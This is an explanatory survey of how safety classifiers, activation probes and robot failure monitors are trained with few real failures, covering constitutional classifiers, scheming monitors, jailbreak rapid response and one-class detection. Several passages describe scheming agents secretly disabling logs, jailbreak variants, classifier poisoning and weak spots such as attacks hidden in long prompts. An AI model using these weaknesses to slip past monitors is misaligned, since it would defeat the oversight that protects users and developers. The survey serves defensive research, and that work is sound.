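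The remedy helps most when labeled failures are few. In one simulation, a car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 safe expert drives and a varying number of random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. The last two rows give the critic's balanced accuracy at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

| Random drives added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
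| Share of the data showing a failure | 0% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Known failures only | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| Known failures plus high uncertainty | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The experiment suits the method, though. The experts avoided the unsafe states and moved at random elsewhere, so the unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the unsafe ones. States outside the map were also unfamiliar but safe, and Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there using the car's true position, which a real robot may not have.

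They also tested a physical robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower, using 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell 82% of the time with a filter that used only known failures, and 8% of the time with the uncertainty rule. In a simulated task with a stack of three blocks, the rule reduced failures from 30% to 20%, but the share of actions that the filter overrode rose from 7% to 38%.

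Disagreement among the networks can't reveal a mistake they all share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery region where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement stayed low across the map, and the car hit an obstacle despite the filter.

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's errors directly. At each step, they compare the latent state the model predicted with the one computed from the new camera image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, and the filter steered it away in time. The filter starts with the largest radius it allows because it has no past errors to use yet. After that, it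 becomes more cautious only once a prediction has gone wrong, so the first mistake must leave enough time to recover.

### How many safe actions the filter refuses

A filter's miss rate has to be read together with the share of safe actions it refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a ball had to travel through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. They built three filters and set each one's threshold to miss about 2% of hazardous actions.

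| What the filter's input was trained on | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that it missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Predicting the next latent state and the safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| The safety labels alone, in a separate network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of the runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The third filter reduced wall contact to 6% and block contact to 1%.

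The world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the third did in 86% of the pairs. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's training didn't preserve that information, so a better classifier on top couldn't recover it. The average was also misleading, because the first filter met its 2% target for hazards in general but missed 15% of those caused by the block.

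To compare latent states before building a filter, Mootz and colleagues group similar states and actions into cells. They then measure *overlap*, the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one hazardous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96 to 97% for the world model's latent state and 44 to 46% for the separate network's.

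These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate network also learned from about 96,000 labeled actions, roughly 16,000 of them hazardous. With fifty labeled failures, it might not learn to represent the block either.

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible compromise by starting from a pretrained image model and adjusting it while training the filter. This substantially improved collision avoidance in their simulations. But the adjustment changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer works, and the filter has to rely on the critic alone. They found that checking the world model's predicted next state was probably better when the image model suited the world model well, and that using the critic alone was better otherwise.

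### Specifying a failure with one image

A filter trained to prevent spills is no help if the user later wants to keep objects out of one corner of a table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure after training, by supplying a single image such as a photo of objects in the forbidden corner. The filter counts the current latent state as a failure if its similarity to the latent state computed from the photo is above a threshold. The critic's training uses images from the recordings as forbidden outcomes, so the critic doesn't need retraining when the user picks a new one.

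Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. In 30 recorded sweeps toward forbidden areas, the filter kept the chocolates far enough away in over 98% of the states. They compared it with three ordinary filters, each trained for a different part of the table. When the forbidden area lay between two of those parts, none of the three detected the danger, but the filter with the photo did.

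The filter needs more labeled data than the single image. In a simulated driving task, using raw similarity between latent states to judge danger reduced balanced accuracy from 94% to 76%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to judge similarity by where the objects were, using 300 recordings labeled with the objects' positions, and set the threshold with another 4,000 labeled images. The photo specifies which position to avoid, but the labels were needed to make the filter compare positions in the first place. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the photo resembles images from the world model's training, so a photo of a broken glass wouldn't help a robot whose recordings contain no broken glass.

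## Can failures written by people or language models replace real ones?

Failures for a monitor that reads text can simply be written, whereas producing a spill or a crash takes a robot or a simulator. A company with ten recorded dangerous commands can ask a language model for a thousand more, or, if it has none, describe what it wants to block and ask for examples. No real database has to be wiped, and the examples come with labels because the writer knows what each one is meant to show. It is still uncertain whether a classifier trained on such examples also recognizes real failures.

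### Turning a policy into training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of such rules: Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals on the strictest list of the treaty against chemical weapons. The process then runs as follows:

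1. A language model writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Sharma and colleagues use a model without safety training, since an ordinary one would often refuse.
2. A second model removes any refusals that got in anyway.
3. Further models and scripts translate, paraphrase and disguise the remaining examples to make them more varied.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations and train a classifier on the mixture.
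5. They set the threshold and measure how often the classifier blocks real users.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If the only harmless examples in the training data were recipes and travel plans, the classifier could learn to flag all chemistry as dangerous, not just weapons requests. The constitution therefore includes harmless categories close to the forbidden ones, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

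An early version of the system, which prioritized blocking attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the harmless categories, reset the thresholds and varied the examples more. After these changes, a system for the same kinds of weapons had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Because they changed several things at once, these figures don't show how much the harmless examples contributed. If one conversation in 10,000 were a real request for help with a weapon, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would still mean 38 false alarms for every real request.

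People can also collect the closely matched harmless cases by hand. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts supplied "hard negatives", harmless questions that look like such requests, such as how hackers carried out a well-known data breach in 2017. The probe the researchers chose for further work raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of hard negatives. A test on ordinary prompts alone would have understated the false alarm rate for people who work in security by a factor of almost ten.

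Using a language model to filter synthetic failures can remove the examples most useful for training a monitor. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors for *scheming*, in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal its users didn't give it. They generated 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them with scheming. If a language model checked the records meant to show scheming and discarded those in which it detected none, it would discard the subtlest cases, which are probably the ones a monitor built on a similar model would miss.

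Storf and colleagues avoid this by giving the filter the agent's secret goal and the plan for pursuing it, neither of which the monitor ever gets. The filter then only has to check whether the agent followed the plan. Other filters check for something unrelated to scheming, such as whether the record looks realistic.

### When neither side can share its data

Sometimes real examples exist, but the people who have them can't share them. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the US Department of Energy, developed a classifier for conversations about building nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude models in a secure environment, the NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy,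 medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing.

Anthropic turned this list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The synthetic prompts let both organizations examine the same cases without revealing anything confidential.

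In a preliminary test on synthetic data, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three quarters of them were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have a 20% chance of flagging none of those 80. The lack of false positives is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would rarely flag real users' harmless prompts.

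The classifier did raise false alarms when it began monitoring a share of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic concludes that real conversations often fall into gray areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

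The company also reports that the classifier caught prompts written by the company's testers, who didn't know it was running. That makes this a fairer test than the synthetic prompts. But the testers were still writing alarming prompts on purpose, and the company gives no detection rate for real attempts.

### From written examples to real conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measures how well probes trained on synthetic text work on real text. The probes detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. This target is broader than failure, but labels are similarly scarce.

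The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, invent pairs of situations with the same kinds of people and the same general subject. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that were as alike as the situations allowed. The messages varied in language, tone and length. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages rated between 4 and 7 or rated with low confidence. About 8,000 messages remained.

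Probes trained on these messages reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six existing datasets, which included real chats, medical records and social-media posts. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tried as a classifier detected 55%, but it used far more compute. They therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a slower check.

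Adding as few as 32 real labeled examples from the dataset in question, half of them high-stakes, significantly improved the probes. With more of these examples, the probes did better than prompting Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations they read. Training on both the synthetic messages and the real examples worked better than training on the real examples alone, even when there were 256 of them, and the difference was largest when there were few.

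The AUROC figure probably overstates how well the probes would do in ordinary use. GPT-4o both wrote the training data and labeled the test data, so a probe can score well by copying GPT-4o's judgment. That judgment seems reasonable, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the cases and with each other on 78%. But the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data, and cases like these caused trouble for the nuclear classifier.

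Storf and colleagues ran agents in working computer environments and gave some of them a secret second task, such as disabling a log. They used code, rather than a language model, to check whether the agent had succeeded. The monitors were language models instructed to rate how suspicious a run looked, and the researchers used the synthetic records to choose the instructions. Choosing the best of several sets of instructions this way produced a monitor that also detected sabotage in the 7,500 test runs. A more extensive automatic search did not improve results on those runs any further and led to overfitting.

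The test left out runs in which an agent received a secret task but didn't complete it, which made up about 49% of all runs with such a task. The results are therefore of little use for judging unsuccessful attempts, which might be the first warning a company gets. The agents were also instructed to misbehave, and an agent that schemes without being told to may act differently.

Training examples can also fail because they all share a property, such as length, that nobody thought to vary. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed inside or next to huge amounts of code. Their simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. In a prompt of a million tokens, a 200-token request makes up only 0.02% of the tokens being averaged. A probe that takes the highest score from any ten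 consecutive tokens missed 3% of the long attacks, although it had also trained only on short ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

### When the classifier learns the writer's style

Suppose a company trains a classifier on safe commands from its own log and dangerous commands written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's commands might have tidier comments or more descriptive file names. The classifier can then separate the two groups perfectly by recognizing GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about danger. It will also get a perfect score on a test set made the same way, but it will miss a dangerous command that a real agent writes in its usual style.

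Tyagi and Heimersheim suspected that their spam probes had learned the generator's style. This would be a *spurious correlation*, which *Chasing Shadows* (2025) defines as a feature that correlates with the label but has nothing to do with the task. The paper also warns that training on machine-written data can make a model's output less diverse.

Having the same model write both classes, as McKenzie and colleagues did, removes the most obvious difference in style but not differences in vocabulary. When they first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. Even with a more elaborate process, a classifier using only word counts got 88.9% of the training labels right. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. They removed the messages that contained the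 most misleading words.

The probes learned more than vocabulary, since a classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the real datasets. However, they still relied on some shortcuts. For example, a probe rated a message about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but rated the same message as low-stakes without the word "emergency".

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which deals with legal communications, describes a stricter procedure. A program first draws up a specification of each document, including details such as its type, deadline and possible sanction, and computes the labels from it before producing the text. To check for shortcuts in the text that reveal the labels, the developers train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a certain phrase. If this classifier predicts a label better than chance,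 the source material goes back for rewriting. The developers also plant shortcuts on purpose to make sure the check would find them.

This rule is too strict for some safety data, since the word "crisis" is evidence about the stakes. A developer can still use the check to find features that shouldn't matter, like length. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that nobody has thought of by having a language model read unlabeled examples and propose patterns that recur in them but aren't necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a small true-or-false test that a program can run on the whole dataset. Edited versions of the texts then help show whether the pattern affects the classifier.

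A probe can also learn to detect the topic instead of the failure. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found that probes could identify a prompt's subject area from a model's internal features almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model was about to do reached only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. If the written failures are mostly about banking and the safe cases are mostly about cooking, a probe can score very well by detecting banking.

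### Writing a thousand variants of one attack

Starting from a real failure might reduce these problems, because the generator has something to imitate. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a language model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The paper assumed that a company can recognize a successful jailbreak only after the model has answered. The company then has one example of a new attack method and wants to block others like it.

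They used six attack methods. For each, they gave the example to a language model, which summarized how the attack worked and then applied the same method to a different harmful request. They repeated this 1,000 times per method and combined the results with harmless user queries. They compared five defenses built from this data, three of which improve or replace the guard, a separate model that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model.

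| Defense | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guard further on the attacks and harmless queries | Best on both the original methods and altered versions |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but not harmless queries | Very good on the original methods, much worse on altered versions |
| Embeddings | Fits a logistic regression to numerical summaries of the prompts | Also got much worse on altered versions |
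| Examples in the guard's prompt | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt | Lost less on altered versions |
| Added instructions | Appends text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralize the attack | Sometimes did better on altered versions, but gained little from more variants |

With one example per attack method, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold, and more than 15-fold on altered versions of the same methods. For example, if the original attack disguised a request with one kind of code, the altered version used another. The 15-fold reduction shows that the guard can handle changes to a known attack, but none of the tests involved an entirely new method.

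The guard improved because the generated attacks were varied. When Peng and colleagues trained it on copies of the single example instead, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over original and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at generating variants. The training set was the same size in both cases.

This seems to conflict with Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that too many synthetic spam emails made probes worse. The results may differ because language models had written or modified many of the attacks in the benchmark, so learning the style of machine-written text would harm a classifier less there than when the spam is written by people. Peng and colleagues mention that similarity between the models that write the attacks and those that write the variants could influence the results. The two groups also trained different kinds of classifier.

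The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, but this result may be too favorable because the harmless queries for training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may come from the guard adapting to that collection. Attackers who know that a company trains on their prompts can also write prompts that corrupt the classifier, as *Rapid Poison* demonstrates.

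The method also needs an attack to succeed first. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough on its own when a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage, as is the case with any catastrophe. The method would still help if people tended to test new jailbreaks on minor requests, such as getting a model to swear, before using them for something worse.

### Forced failures and a model's own failures

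Written failures pose a further problem for activation probes, which measure what happens inside the model. Suppose a developer wants to detect when an agent is about to steal money, but the agent has never done so. The developer can write an account of a theft, run it through the agent's model as if the agent had produced it, and record the activations. This is an *off-policy* example. In an *on-policy* example, the model commits the theft on its own. The activations could differ even if the text is identical, because a model reading about a theft may not be in the same internal state as one planning it.

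Fabien Roger tested off-policy examples in 2023, with the eventual aim of detecting an AI's attempt to seize power. Roger used advice on how to commit theft as a stand-in. Llama 2, the monitored model, would normally refuse to give such advice, so a model without those restrictions wrote it. Roger ran 43 of these answers through Llama 2 and trained a linear probe to separate them from 1,000 ordinary answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught all 46 theft answers held back for testing.

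It also caught most of the answers after another model had rewritten them as stories or translated them into French. More importantly for the question of off-policy data, it still worked when Roger changed the prompt so that Llama 2 would produce the advice itself. Training on one theft answer worked nearly as well. For detecting theft advice in French with very few false alarms, training on one French example worked better than training on all 43 English ones.

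These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because the safe answers came from a general collection of instructions, so the probe could do well by recognizing that a text was about crime. The experiment had no closely matched harmless cases, such as advice on protecting a house from burglars. Roger also pointed out that a probe trained on invented takeover attempts might only learn what a human-written attempt looks like, and put the chance that such a probe would catch the first real attempt at about 50%, if the developers accepted a false-alarm rate of 1%.

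A later small experiment compared the two kinds of examples. The experimenter instructed a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to answer trivia questions and to add a hostile phrase whenever a certain code word appeared in the question. The on-policy failures were answers in which the model added the phrase because of the code word. To make the off-policy failures, the experimenter pasted the phrase onto the end of normal answers to questions without the code word.

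In one setting, the probe could read only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five real failures and five safe answers did better than one trained on five real failures, 308 forced ones and 313 safe answers. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so pasting a phrase onto the end of an answer can't change the activations at the beginning. At the first five tokens, a forced failure is therefore identical to a normal answer to the same question. The 308 forced examples taught the second probe to label normal activations as failures, and the five real failures made up less than 2% of the failures in its training data.

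When the probe could read the whole answer, it was perfect without training on any real failures, unsurprisingly, since the answer contained the pasted phrase. A second, more informative version of the experiment used a larger Qwen model that had to give wrong answers when the code word appeared. The forced failures were wrong answers that the same model had written under a different instruction. Again, a probe that read the whole answer at the model's last layer needed no real examples. At other layers the probe was imperfect, and adding a few real examples improved it modestly.

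Both versions used models that were told to misbehave, and a probe can detect a code word more easily than a hidden intention. Still, the experiment shows that the usefulness of forced failures depends on how early the probe has to detect a failure. Forced failures can be used to train a probe to recognize a harmful act once it appears in the text. If the probe has to react before the act, someone also needs to write the steps that lead up to it, and the model's internal state during those steps has to be similar to its state before a real failure.

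## Can a detector be trained on normal behavior alone?

Simulating failures or writing examples of them requires an idea of what a failure looks like. *One-class learning* doesn't, because the detector learns what normal cases look like and flags departures from them. This suits robots that learn by imitating people, since their training recordings usually contain only successes. But it works only if failures look unusual and most unusual cases are failures.

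### Drawing a boundary around normal cases

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new normal case falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. Their method, the *one-class support vector machine*, first applies a fixed transformation $\phi$ that turns each case $x_i$ into a point in a space with many dimensions. It then looks for a flat boundary that separates these points from the origin by as wide a gap as possible:

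$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0$$

The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary. The boundary's distance from the origin is $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$, so a large $\rho$ and a small $w$ push it toward the data. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far case $i$ falls on the wrong side. A new case $x$ counts as an anomaly if $w\cdot\phi(x)<\rho$. The boundary is flat after the transformation $\phi$ but can be curved in the original measurements, so it can wrap around the normal cases.

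The setting $\nu$ limits the share of training cases left outside the region. With 10,000 recorded commands and $\nu=0.01$, at most 100 end up outside. The method compares training cases in pairs, so the computation it requires grows at least with the square of their number. It also tends to need hand-designed features for inputs such as images.

### Pulling normal cases toward a center

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed transformation with a neural network. Their method, Deep SVDD (for "support vector data description"), trains the network to place all normal cases close to a fixed point $c$:

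$$\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

$W$ stands for the network's weights, and the second term penalizes large weights in each layer $\ell$. After training, the score of a new case is its squared distance from the center, $\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$. To bring all the normal cases close to $c$, the network has to keep the features they share and discard those that vary among them. A case that lacks the shared features should land farther from $c$.

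The network can also get a perfect training score by outputting $c$ for every input, which makes it useless as a detector. Ruff and colleagues prove that this "hypersphere collapse" is possible if training can move $c$, or if the network's layers contain bias terms (constants added whatever the input). They therefore fix $c$ before training, at the average of the network's initial outputs, and leave out the bias terms. A follow-up by Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, is also about preventing collapse.

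Deep SVDD worked well on simple images but poorly on harder ones. Ruff and colleagues treated one class of images at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on handwritten digits. On small color photographs, it ranged from 0.51 for birds, close to chance, to 0.76 for ships. The average over the ten photograph classes was 0.65, the same as for the one-class support vector machine, although the researchers had given that older method a slight advantage by tuning it on some of the test images.

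In another test, they trained the network on 780 photographs of stop signs and used it to detect stop signs that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. The AUROC was 0.80. The signs with the highest anomaly scores included altered ones, but also ordinary signs that were photographed from an odd angle or badly cropped.

### Pushing labeled failures away

A developer who does have a few labeled failures can add them. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), Ruff and colleagues extended the method to use $m$ labeled cases $\tilde{x}_j$ alongside $n$ unlabeled ones that are mostly normal. The label $\tilde{y}_j$ is $+1$ for a normal case and $-1$ for a failure. The new method, Deep SAD, minimizes

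$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j;W)-c\rVert^2\right)^{\tilde{y}_j}$$

plus the same penalty on large weights, with $\eta$ setting how much the labeled cases count. The label is an exponent, so a normal case contributes its squared distance and a failure contributes one divided by its squared distance. A failure at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10 to the sum, while one at 10 adds only 0.1. Training therefore pushes hard on failures close to the center and hardly at all on distant ones. Subtracting the squared distance instead would reward pushing failures away forever, and training diverged when the researchers tried it.

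An ordinary classifier learns what the labeled failures have in common, whereas Deep SAD only requires them to be far from the center, in any direction. Ruff and colleagues tested this by labeling anomalies from a single class and testing on all nine. With few labels, an ordinary classifier did poorly on the classes it hadn't seen, while Deep SAD benefited from the labels and still detected other anomalies. Deep SAD may still be somewhat biased toward the kinds of failure in the labels.

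How much a few labels add seems to depend on how varied normal behavior is. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested Deep SAD on images of clothing, with labeled anomalies from two classes:

| Share of training images that are labeled anomalies | AUROC, one normal class | AUROC, three normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.877 | 0.783 |
| 1% | 0.881 | 0.835 |
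| 10% | 0.904 | 0.845 |

The first 1% of labels made almost no difference when one kind of clothing was normal, but raised AUROC by 0.05 when three kinds were. The labels may have helped more with three kinds because the network, in learning to treat such different items as alike, also placed some anomalies near the center. The gain is only suggestive, since repeated runs varied by about as much.

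The evidence is mixed on whether more varied labeled anomalies help. Ruff and colleagues found that detection improved when the labeled anomalies came from more classes. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) reports that when the anomalies came from several classes, Deep SAD did worse than in the original tests.

### Setting the alarm from successful runs

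Distance from the center has no natural cutoff, and there are no failures to help choose one. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using successful runs that the developer held out of training. The developer takes the highest score in each run and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. With $N$ runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

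where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a 5% target, this is $100\times0.95=95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful run from the 99 earlier ones, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 100th, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five and setting off the alarm. The 5% figure depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. That assumption fails if the lighting changes, a gripper wears out or someone updates the robot's policy.

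The peaks matter because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any time step in a run. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, over 99% of successful runs would trigger at least one.

A threshold set from only a few runs is imprecise. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 successful runs per task. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is then the highest peak score among the 19 runs, and with fewer runs the method couldn't guarantee 5%. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of runs, so the rate for any one set can be higher. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, compared with about 2.5% with 99 runs.

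A target false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high when failures are rare, since nearly all the alarms would be false. A target of 0.1% would take at least 999 successful runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the 5% false-alarm target but miss 95% of failures. Bounding the miss rate in a similar way requires data from real failures.

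### Robot monitors trained without failures

Several groups have combined one-class scores with conformal thresholds to monitor robots that imitate people. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Its best-performing score comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The score is the squared size of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. FAIL-Detect's threshold changes over the course of a run, following the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is set so that about 95% of successful runs should stay below the threshold from start to finish.

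The methods that Xu and colleagues compared with theirs include one from Sentinel, a monitor described in Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Sentinel treats erratic behavior and stalled progress as separate problems. The robots it monitors plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel's first half, STAC, detects erratic behavior by sampling many plans at each step and measuring how much the overlapping parts differ. A robot that steadily pushes a chair into a wall would pass this test because its plans are consistent. To catch such cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to check whether the task is advancing.

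Xu and colleagues tested only STAC and found it slow. In a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, a successful attempt took 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms came after 352. With FAIL-Detect's moving threshold applied to the same score, the alarms came after 119 steps.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. For the observations, it trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on observations from successful runs and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. For the actions, it samples many plans and measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few distinct groups. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go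 right, their variance is large but their entropy is low, because the robot has two clear options.

Huang and colleagues' FoMo-FD monitors surgical robots during four tasks. In simulation, the robot picks up a needle or places a ring over a post, while a physical robot pulls back artificial tissue or inserts a small tube. FoMo-FD uses a world model that predicts the camera image a few steps ahead from the latest images and the commands sent to the arm. Its score is calculated much as in FAIL-Detect, but it measures how unexpected the new image is given those earlier images and commands.

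| Monitor | Tested on | Result | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Four simulated tasks, two physical tasks with towels | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot | On average, before a successful attempt would have ended |
| FIPER | Three simulated and two physical tasks | Caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes | On average, 30% of the way through the maximum length of an attempt |
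| FoMo-FD | Two simulated and two physical surgical tasks | Caught 95.6% of 320 failures and flagged 2.5% of 80 successes | On average, 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

The first two results probably overstate how well the monitors would work without failure data. The FAIL-Detect figures use whichever of its scores did best in each test, and a developer without failure data couldn't know which one to pick. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps to combine based on each method's performance across all five tasks, including the failed runs. They tuned the baselines the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the settings depended on failure data.

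The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover the threshold that Römer and colleagues chose for FIPER. With a threshold it does cover, FIPER flagged only 16% of successes and caught 72% of failures. That 16% is still above the 1 to 10% they aimed for, probably because the test included successes under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. When FIPER required only one of its two warning signs, with the type of threshold they chose, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

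The surgical results are the strongest, but they have limits. The monitor caught 95.6% of failures with a camera on the robot's wrist but only 46% with a fixed camera. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for example by opening the gripper. The monitor caught 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the 90 that the robot produced by itself. Across retrainings from different random starting points, the monitor caught an average of 93.4% of failures and flagged an average of 4.7% of successes. A one-second delay in detection may be acceptable when the robot drops a needle, but not when it cuts an artery.

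The choice of score mattered more than having a world model. When Huang and colleagues kept the same world model but scored how far its prediction was from the actual image, they caught 20% of the failures. Prediction error also rises with harmless variation, because a movement can often continue in more than one normal way. Scoring the model's uncertainty caught only 4%, since that uncertainty doesn't depend on what actually happens next.

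Each method also did best in the paper that introduced it. FAIL-Detect outperformed STAC in Xu and colleagues' tests. In Römer and colleagues' tests, FIPER reached an average balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for STAC. In Huang and colleagues' later tests, FAIL-Detect's score detected 62% of the surgical failures. FIPER's observation score detected 42% and its action score 29%, but Huang and colleagues had adapted both scores and didn't test them together. A vision-language monitor modeled on Sentinel's detected about 20% of the failures and flagged over 12% of the successes. This monitor used a small general-purpose model without special training, and most of the failures were slips and disturbances rather than stalled progress.

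### Harmless novelty and ordinary-looking failures

Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up spills with white and gray towels, then gave it a green one. With one type of control network, it succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts. But in tests with green or crumpled towels, most detection scores became less accurate when their thresholds came from familiar runs. In some cases, the scores flagged nearly every attempt, including the successes.

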